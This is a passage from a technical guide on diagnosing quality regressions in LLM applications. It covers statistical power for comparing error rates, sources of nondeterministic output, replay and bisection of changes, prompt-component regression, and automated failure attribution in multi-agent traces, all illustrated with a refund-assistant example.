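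The other partial solution is to restrict who can read the text. Most of the refund team needs only the versions, settings, hashes and grades. A few approved investigators can open conversations, with each access logged. This restriction slows the investigation when the cause lies in the wording, as Anthropic found in 2025. A complaint form that asks permission to read the conversation can speed up access to relevant cases, but it doesn't cover customers who never noticed their answer was wrong.

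Once an investigator has access to a useful case, the team can often write a replacement without personal data. In the headphones case, it could invent a customer and an order but keep the product, the type of seller and the 20 days since purchase. The team should run the replacement several times to check that it still produces the 14-day answer. If it does, the team can delete the original conversation and keep the replacement as a permanent test.

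## Finding the change behind a regression

With its records and permanent test cases, the refund team can look for the change that raised the error rate from 4% to 9%. The search has five steps:

1. Confirm that the answers got worse.
2. List the recorded differences between the good period and the bad one.
3. Restore the whole old state and check that the old error rate returns.
4. Add or remove changes and measure the error rate each time.
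5. Repeat the decisive comparison on new questions, because the largest of several measured differences is usually partly luck.

### How many answers to grade

Something changes in most weeks, so a team that mistakes chance variation for a regression will usually find a change to blame. It can avoid this mistake by grading enough answers before it looks for a cause.

Suppose the team grades n answers from each version, using different questions, and the true error rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is

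SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the team reports a change only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to pass that bar 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting |p₁ − p₂| to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

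For rates of 4% and 9%, this is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0819) / 0.0025, or about 380 answers per version. With only 100 per version, the team would miss the regression about 70% of the time.

The team needs fewer answers if it asks both versions the same questions, because only the questions whose grade changes affect the comparison. If a share b of the questions goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right, then

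n = 2.8² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

On the refund team's 1,000 questions, 60 answers became wrong and 10 became right, so the number of wrong answers rose from 40 to 90. The first row of the table uses these numbers, and the other two rows use assumed numbers.

| Comparison | Answers per version, different questions | Assumed changes per 1,000 shared questions | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
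| 4% or 9% errors | 380 | 60 newly wrong, 10 newly right | 210 |
| 4% or 5% errors | 6,700 | 25 newly wrong, 15 newly right | 3,100 |
| 80% or 77% accuracy | 2,900 | 100 newly wrong, 70 newly right | 1,500 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, testing both models on the same questions roughly halves the variance of the difference between their scores.

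McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. For the refund team, z = (60 − 10) / √(60 + 10) ≈ 6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test treats each answer as fixed, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how much the answers would differ in a second run.

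The team can measure this noise by running the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If 10 answers per 1,000 change from right to wrong between two runs of the old version, and another 10 change from wrong to right, then about 10 of the 60 new errors are probably noise, and all 10 apparent improvements may be noise too.

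Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the number of shared questions as

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, K is the number of answers per question from each version, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between repeated answers to the same question, and ω² is the variance of the true difference from question to question. In the paper's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further answers help less and less, because ω² doesn't shrink.

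Extra wordings of the same question don't count as new questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions when it computes its margins of error. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Testing agents on a budget

Agents need more runs because an early difference can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the benchmark run. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 benchmark runs, and a 1-point gain about 36, according to the paper's power analysis as summarized in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

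*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models. That many runs would give a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in a scenario. Bhardwaj's tool can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, so that a team doesn't mistake a small, noisy test for proof that nothing changed.

The tool also needs fewer runs because it uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the refund team knows that the old error rate is 4% and wants to know whether the new one is 9%. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.09/0.04 = 2.25 for every wrong answer and by 0.91/0.96 ≈ 0.95 for every correct one. If the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), the team concludes that the answers got worse. If it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95), the team concludes that they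 didn't. If the rate really is 9%, this takes roughly 80 answers on average, while a comparable test of fixed size takes about 130. Sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Part of the variation comes from random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation on models that allow that setting, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because the team would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

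Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPU software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. A different order can change the rounding slightly, which can decide between two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. The refund assistant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post that identifies this changing load as the main reason hosted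 models are inconsistent. Different chips and software versions can also cause rounding differences that change the answer.

Engineers can prevent much of this by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source serving system, supports this even at temperatures above zero. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Zhao and colleagues measured up to 74% lower throughput with this method, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs it can slow its whole batch by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with specially designed GPU code and a fixed software stack. These tests used different models and hardware, so they don't establish a typical slowdown.

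CoRun keeps the faster GPU code and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then fills any empty places in the batch while the model generates its answers. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than when forcing the order of additions. In a test with 32 prompts for each of three models, the outputs matched exactly, although each had at most eight tokens. The method works best on busy servers, because filling a nearly empty batch wastes most of the computation.

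*Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to cover the whole serving system, including how it splits long prompts and reuses cached text. Even then, the guarantee is narrow, and CoRun's doesn't extend to other hardware, number formats or versions of the GPU code.

Deterministic serving would let the refund team reproduce the 14-day answer exactly, but to compare two versions, the team would still need to test both on many questions. Changing one word of the prompt changes the model's arithmetic, which may flip a few borderline answers in either direction.

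### Restoring the old state

The team then compares records from the good and bad periods. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, can compare two runs by matching their model calls, so an edited prompt appears as one changed call instead of one missing call and one new one. NovaFabric returns separate exit codes for "found a difference" and "could not compare", so automated checks don't report a missing record as a regression. For agents that take different routes through a task, Wu and colleagues merge several runs into one graph, which shows where the routes split.

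The refund team's list contains the index, the prompt, the model and the provider's servers, which the team can't see. The team restores the old versions of the first three and runs the 1,000 questions again. About 40 answers should be wrong. If 90 are wrong, something else has changed, and testing those three would waste time. If the team uses a language model to mark answers, that grader could have changed. The team can check by marking the stored old answers again.

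The replay needs the same data as the original run, as well as the same versions. Here, that means the original date and the original result of the order lookup. The customer bought the headphones 20 days before asking, so if the team repeats the question a month later with the current date, the 30-day limit has passed and the correct answer is different.

Programs can also contain state that nobody recorded. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email and music apps. Liu and Lu reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. With the recorded random seed, only 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator to that seed before every step, 68 did.

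A seed fixes where the random number generator starts, but the next number also depends on how many the program has already drawn. AppWorld draws a number at each login to set when the login expires, and only runs with repeated logins failed to match. Of these 30 runs, one matched with the seed alone and 27 matched with the resets. All 41 runs with at most one login matched either way.

In 24 of the 25 runs that first differed in printed text, the final database changes and test results still matched. But Liu and Lu found two restored states that passed every check and then produced different database entries after the same password-reset request, because their random number generators were at different points. A team that needs exact replay should record the generator's state at each step, or the random values themselves.

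A seed can fix the random draws in a model call but not the rounding, so the same draw can still select a different token.

### Bisection and rollback

Bisection puts the changes in order, tests the state halfway through, discards the half that can't contain the fault, and repeats with the rest. It can search 16 changes with four tests. Each test needs enough questions to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time.

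Suppose the refund team deploys its three changes to a test system in the order index, prompt, model:

| State of the test system | Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 40 | 4% |
| New index | 50 | 5% |
| New index and prompt | 50 | 5% |
| New index, prompt and model | 90 | 9% |

The team counts a state as bad if its error rate is above 6.5%, halfway between the rates at the two ends. It first tests the new index and prompt with the old model and gets 5%, which counts as good. Only the model change comes after that state, so bisection points to the model.

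The earlier comparison of live answers pointed to the prompt, because the shop's customers got the new model before the new prompt. Both measurements can be right, since a change's effect can depend on which other changes are already in place. Bisection also leaves out the possible 1-point rise from the index. The team would need about 3,100 shared questions to confirm that rise.

A single rollback restores one component of the current system to show how much undoing that change would help now. Restoring the old model brings the error rate down to 5%. Restoring the old prompt should bring it down to about 6%, the rate in live answers that used the new index and model with the old prompt. The team might reasonably choose to restore the prompt, because it controls the prompt and the provider may soon retire the old model.

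The live figure came from different customers on different days, so the team should check it by giving the old prompt to a random half of sessions. Telling 6% from 9% takes about 1,200 graded answers in each half. If the errors are doing serious harm, the team should roll back for everyone first and investigate on the test system.

A successful rerun after a rollback proves little by itself. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks three times each, without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the model ran at temperature zero. A rerun can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but they couldn't find the data. In a rerun, they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark counted the answer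 as correct.

### Replay with recorded tool results

Replay lets the team test a change on real cases without repeating everything around it. The modes differ in which parts run again.

| Mode | Model calls | Tool results | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Recorded | Recorded | Nothing, since no part runs again |
| Harness replay | Recorded | Recorded | Changes to the harness code |
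| Mock replay | New | Recorded | A new model or prompt |
| Partial replay | Recorded up to a chosen step, then new | Recorded up to the same step, then new | A change made at that step |
| Live replay | New | New | The whole system in today's conditions |

Different tools use different names for the same type of replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's "mocked" replay is the same as harness replay in the table, because it reuses the model's responses as well as the tool results.

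*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes mock replay, as the table defines it. Its example is an agent that investigates database failures. In one incident, the agent checked the network, found that one server had stopped accepting connections, and traced the problem to a lack of memory. Mock replay tests a new model by giving it the recorded tool results from that incident. It then compares the new model's observations and inferences at each step, and its final verdict, with the original model's.

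Because the tool results are the same, a different verdict must come from the new model, the new prompt or chance, not from a change in the servers or their logs. To measure how often the verdict changes by chance, the team can replay the old model several times too.

The same records can serve as regression tests. The paper describes a plan to replay 50 incidents with a different prompt version and measure how often the verdicts agree, but it reports no results yet. The incidents should have causes that people have confirmed, because a new verdict can agree with an old one that was wrong.

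Mock replay fails when the new version makes a tool call that the old one never made. Suppose the refund assistant's record contains only an order lookup, and the new model also tries to look up the seller's details. The record has no response for that call. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder stops by default at any such call and reports an error. It also reports recorded responses that the new run never used.

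A team that scores only the completed replays will underestimate the effect of a change, because those are the replays where the new version made the same requests as the old one. Suppose 40 of 50 replays finish and 38 of them reach the old verdict. The agreement rate is 95% among the completed replays, but it could be anywhere from 76% to 96% across all 50.

The refund team can avoid many of these gaps by keeping working copies of its data as well as recorded results. It can then run any new search on the saved index and new lookups on a test copy of the order database. Tools that act on the world, such as one that pays out a refund, need substitutes that don't carry out the action.

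Partial replay avoids the problem by running the agent live after the chosen step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes several changes an investigator can make at that step, such as replacing a tool result, editing the history or switching to another model. The tool then runs the rest of the task many times to give a range of outcomes. It also reports how often a replay repeats the original actions, since hosted models don't reliably repeat them.

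Luan and colleagues tested partial replay on 536 failed runs. Complete reruns produced the same failure 68% of the time, and replaying the recorded steps before the failure raised this to 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three steps and 26 when it reused nine or more. The remaining differences came partly from the steps that ran live. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but refused the repeated one because of a traffic limit.

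### Finding the part of a prompt responsible

If the evidence points to the prompt, the team still has to find which edit caused the problem. It can use ablation, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's system prompt, or vary all the parts together and estimate their effects with a statistical regression.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this with the question "3+2=". Each prompt could begin with one of seven instructions or none, and could include any of ten worked examples, five of them wrong. This makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by that probability for the question alone. They then fitted

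score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇ + error

where each x is 1 if the prompt contains that part and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how much its part raises or lowers the score on average.

This sum explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, after adjusting for the number of terms. The incorrect example "1+3=2" lowered both models' scores. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" had almost no effect on Mistral-7B (+0.05) but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.06, from a starting value of 3.32. A team should therefore test its prompt on its current model and again after switching models.

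The fit improved when Lauziere and colleagues added terms for combinations of examples. Two wrong examples together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The experiment used only one arithmetic question, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about prompts for a support assistant, but the method applies to them too.

Switching edits on or off at random for each question can save a lot of grading. Suppose refunds v12 contains five edits, and one of them causes the whole rise from 6% to 9%. Removing one edit at a time takes about 7,200 answers, with 1,200 for the full prompt and 1,200 for each of the five shortened versions. Random switching takes only about 2,400, because each edit is in the prompt for about half of the answers, so the same answers can be used to test all five. The estimate for each edit is then an average over prompts with and without the others, so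 an edit that does harm only alongside another will look less harmful than it is in v12.

There is about a 19% chance that at least one of the four harmless edits will look significant at the 5% level. Using a 1% level for each edit corrects for this but requires about 50% more answers. When one edit stands out, the team can compare v12 with and without that edit on new questions, using customers' current index and model.

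## Finding the step or document behind one bad answer

The refund team found harmful changes by comparing error rates over many questions. Sometimes a team instead has to explain a single failure, such as one wrong answer that cost a customer a lot of money. It then has one trace in which to look for the cause. For an agent, identifying the component and step responsible for a failed run is called failure attribution.

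Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with five cooperating agents, each of which is a model call with its own instructions. They handle the headphones question like this:

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order agent | Found that the customer bought the headphones from the shop 20 days ago |
| 2 | Search agent | Returned the refund policy and the terms for outside sellers |
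| 3 | Policy agent | Wrote that the return limit is 14 days |
| 4 | Checking agent | Approved the policy agent's statement |
| 5 | Reply agent | Told the customer that it was too late to return the headphones |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 each contain a mistake. Step 2 may also contain one, if the search agent should have left out the terms for outside sellers.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating this search and defined what it should find. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a successful one. The steps before it stay the same, and the steps after it can change in response. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

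t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

In the example, step 3 is decisive because correcting the policy agent's statement would let the later agents reach the right answer. Correcting step 5 would also give the customer the right answer, but step 5 comes later. If the search agent's result counts as an error, step 2 is decisive instead.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The runs average 9 steps in the part where software assembled the team of agents for each task, and 29 steps in the part where people designed the system. Experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The benchmark tests whether a language model acting as a judge can identify the same agent and step from each log.

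In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs, but the best score for identifying the right step was 14.2%. A random guess at the step would be right about 11% of the time in a 9-step run and 3% in a 29-step run.

The definition of a decisive step is causal, but the experts chose their labels by reading. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends correcting the marked step and running the rest again, but nobody did this. The paper cites an earlier study of 150 runs in which failures to check work properly were also common in successful runs, so a judge that blames the checking agent whenever a run fails might be blaming something that usually does no harm.

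Few researchers have tested their labels by experiment. In the same paper, two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

### What a complete trace is worth

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, without those inputs, developers can't reliably find the responsible step in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. In the headphones run, a log of outputs would contain the policy agent's statement about 14 days. It wouldn't show whether the agent had received the refund policy and ignored it, or had received only the terms for outside sellers.

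Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the missing information matters. They collected 380 runs from three systems, and 220 of the runs failed. Two of the systems use several agents to answer questions that need web searches and calculations. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that fixes bugs in software. A layer between each system and its model recorded every request and response. Each trace also includes a description of the system, including its code and its agents' prompts and tools.

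Experts labeled each failed run independently, then discussed the uncertain cases. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the responsible step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The table shows how often a judge matched these labels. In the first four rows, the judge is an agent that can search the trace for the parts it needs. In the last row, it can also rerun the system.

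| What the judge had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without the system's description | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Complete traces raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 76%, which is the relative gain. With complete traces, the judge found the right step in about 67 of the 220 runs instead of about 37, and was still wrong in more than two thirds of them.

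Removing the inputs reduced step accuracy the most, by 11 points, while removing the system's description reduced it by 7. Removing both reduced it by 13 points, less than the sum of 18, probably because the two overlap. For example, an agent's instructions appear both in the system's description and in the input to each of its model calls. A team that can keep only one is therefore better off keeping the inputs, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

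Letting the judge rerun the system helped much less. The judge picked candidate steps from the trace, then reran the system from those points under different conditions. This raised its score from 67 runs to 73. That gain could be due to chance unless the judge got almost no runs wrong that it had previously got right. The replay was also limited. *Attributing Agent Failures* notes that it followed the changed run for only three more steps, so a correction whose benefit appears ten steps later would look useless.

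The judge in these tests also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores with complete traces fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step. The refund team would usually have the correct answer, because its staff can look up the right return limit, but a team whose agents write research reports often wouldn't.

Accuracy also depends on how the judge reads the trace. A judge that received the whole trace at once found the right step in 28% of runs. One that read a step at a time and stopped when it identified an error found the right step in 17%. One that repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the error found it in 13%. Like bisection over changes, this last method can't recover from a wrong choice early on.

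TraceElephant defines the decisive step slightly differently from Who&When, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. In the headphones run, the decisive step is therefore the checking agent's at step 4, while under Who&When's definition it is step 3. Both answers are useful to the shop, since fixing the policy agent prevents this mistake and fixing the checking agent might prevent others too. But a judge that gives one answer gets no credit under the other definition.

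### Scores from newer models

Later models do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge that Chen and colleagues name. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave Who&When logs to several more recent models (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The table compares these models' step accuracy with results from *FALAT* (2026), which uses dependencies between steps to narrow the search, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026).

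| Judge | Source | Short, automatically assembled runs | Long, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *FALAT* | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Best version of FALAT | *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
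| Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| BLADE | Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |

The best of these judges misses the decisive step in almost half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones. The judges are much better at naming the agent, which Opus 5 did in 82% of the long runs.

The table can't show which recent model is best. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. With 28 runs, a score of 39% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long runs is a single run. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than that.

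These scores are too low for a team to accept a judge's answer without checking it, but high enough to save work. In a 29-step run, an investigator who tests steps in random order finds the decisive one on the first try about 3% of the time. Starting with the step that Opus 4.8 names would raise this to roughly 39%. *FALAT* reports that its wrong answers are usually only a few steps from the decisive one, so the investigator could test the neighboring steps next.

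In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues looked for signs that models recognize the faulty step even when they don't name it. They ran small open-weight models on the logs and recorded the numbers each model computed internally at the end of every step. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a step is the decisive one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best way of asking the model directly found it in 14.3%. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

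Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers express. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the probe, because it learned from labeled runs and the prompted model didn't. The probe may have picked up the annotators' habits, such as a tendency to mark early steps. Zheng and colleagues got better evidence by strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2% on the short runs. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it.

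### How each step used its sources

A log of which step used which earlier result doesn't show where a mistake began. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly calculates that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the error. Each of these steps depends on the ones before it, but only the misreading introduced the mistake.

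Their system, BLADE, looks for such points in three stages. It uses Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each.

1. For every step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. For each step, BLADE picks up to two of the most likely sources and asks Jev how the step used them. The step may have used a source faithfully, introduced an error or passed on an existing one.
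3. Jev reads the whole trace again, together with these findings, and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one without a finding.

In the headphones run, the second stage should find that the policy agent applied a rule to goods it doesn't cover, and that the reply agent passed on an existing error.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs in five groups. Two groups come from Who&When and contain natural failures. The other three come from *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. To make these runs, researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the labels are based on an experiment rather than on someone's reading of the log.

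BLADE's step accuracy was 31.0% and 54.0% on the natural failures, and between 56.6% and 80.9% on the inserted ones. Averaged over the five groups, it beat giving Jev the whole trace by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6). It cost an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 runs.

The links between steps did not produce this gain on their own. Across the four groups that Guo and colleagues examined in detail, adding only the links changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points. Adding the findings about how each step used its sources raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in every group. This fits the distinction between a source recorded as "used" and one that actually influenced the step. Knowing that the policy agent received both pages narrows the search, but an investigator also has to compare the agent's statement with the pages.

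Inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones. When BLADE flagged a step as introducing an error, that step was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the largest group of inserted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When's natural failures. Real runs often contain several small mistakes, most of which don't decide the outcome. BLADE also did better on shorter runs. In the same group of inserted errors, it found the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% of longer ones.

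A benchmark of inserted errors can also contain clues that reveal where the errors are. Guo and colleagues found that some *Who&When Pro* traces included a separate record of the coordinating agent's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only event that didn't match this record, so a judge could have found it without understanding the task. They removed the record before testing any method, but scores from studies that left it in could be too high.

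Inserted errors can also help train a judge. *AgenTracer* used them, along with replay, to train one with 8 billion parameters. It reports that this small model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. A company could also insert known errors into its own agent's successful runs and check how often a judge finds them before relying on that judge for real failures.

### When experts disagree

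All these scores assume that each run has a single correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many runs don't. Three experts read 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

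Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how the agents should have worked. In one example, one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks writing code first is acceptable, so only the first expert sees a mistake in the opening step. More careful reading wouldn't settle this. An experiment could show whether searching first would have led to the right answer, but both approaches might succeed.

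In and colleagues turned the experts' marks into a ranking called MP-Bench, with the steps that all three marked at the top. They ran each judge three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them. They then compared the two rankings with a score called nDCG, which gives more credit for placing important steps near the top. If rᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step in position i, then

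DCG = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4 + …

and nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the ideal order. On this scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 for the long, hand-crafted runs, compared with 0.24 for random rankings. For the short runs, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.42.

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models only appeared bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks allowed a single answer. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Their scores are not comparable with accuracy, because a judge can score well without putting the most important step first. Suppose all three experts mark step 3 and one expert marks step 4, but the judge ranks step 4 first and step 3 second. Its score is

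(1/1 + 3/1.585) / (3/1 + 1/1.585) ≈ 0.80

although its first choice would count as wrong on Who&When.

The experts were also doing a different task. Two people who mark different sets of mistakes may still agree on which mistake decided the outcome. Chen and colleagues had each expert choose a single step, and the experts agreed fairly well, but the judge still found that step in only 30% of runs. BLADE's results on inserted errors show that models also answer incorrectly when an experiment has established the label, though *DeFA* (2026) points out that more than one answer can be acceptable in some of these runs. Ambiguous labels probably explain some but not all of the low scores.

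MP-Bench suggests that a team investigating a failure ask several judge models and start with the steps that most of them name. Different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same model, and combining them helped. Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 0.44 on the long runs, on a version of the score that gives more weight to the steps all the experts marked. Asking Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B once each raised this to 0.50.

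Asking judges also saves people a lot of time. The experts took about 31 minutes to read each long run and 14 minutes to read each short one, or about 346 hours in total. But judges who agree may all be making the same mistake, so the team still needs to correct the suspected step and rerun what follows.

### Retrieved, cited and influential documents

In a system that answers questions from documents, the likely cause of a bad answer is often a passage rather than a step. The trace shows which passages the model received, and the answer shows which ones it cited. To find out which passages affected the answer, an investigator can remove one at a time and ask the same question again.

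Suppose the refund team asks its original assistant the headphones question 100 times with both passages in the input, then 100 times with each passage removed in turn. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Model's input | Cited in the original answer? | Answers that gave the 14-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | – | 80 of 100 |
| Without the refund policy | Yes | 88 of 100 |
| Without the terms for outside sellers | No | 5 of 100 |

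The passage the assistant didn't cite caused most of the wrong answers. Removing the cited refund policy had little effect. Wrong answers rose from 80 to 88, which is about one and a half standard errors and may be due to chance. If the rise is real, the refund policy was helping the model avoid the error.

If the provider reveals the probabilities of the model's next words, the team can measure influence with fewer replays. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define the influence of a passage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with the passage, p, and without it, p′:

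D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / p′(w))

The sum runs over the possible outputs w. It is 0 if removing the passage changes nothing, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Treating the example as a choice between "14" and "30", the terms for outside sellers have an influence of

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.95) ≈ 1.91

while the refund policy's influence is only about 0.03. This measure can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a passage made the wrong answer more or less likely. To diagnose an error, the team should also look at the change in the probability of the wrong answer itself, which here falls from 80% to 5%.

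Without access to probabilities, a team may miss a passage's effect. If removing a passage lowers the probability of the model's first choice from 90% to 60%, a system that always picks the most probable word will still give the same answer. The answer may also stay the same because another passage says the same thing. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one.

Testing passages one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many. ContextCite, the 2024 method for attributing an answer to parts of the input, instead removes random groups of passages and measures how probable the original answer remains after each removal. It then estimates a weight for each passage, much like the statistical regression over prompt parts, but favors solutions in which most weights are zero because usually only a few passages matter. According to Faizan and Alharthi's summary,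 removing passages with high weights lowered the answer's probability more than removing passages with low weights, as expected if the weights measure influence.

ProvenAI removes one document at a time. Faizan and Alharthi ran it with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions that each require information from two documents, and the search returned ten passages per question. Citing the right documents didn't guarantee a correct answer. The model's citations scored an average of 71.55% for matching the documents that the benchmark lists as necessary, but it answered only 53.53% of the questions correctly.

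Neither figure measures influence, which ProvenAI tests by removing each of the ten passages in turn. This takes about 11 model calls per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched the test off for the full set and report it for a single example. In that example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents the benchmark lists. ProvenAI classed one of these two as influential and the other as not. It also classed seven of the eight uncited passages as influential.

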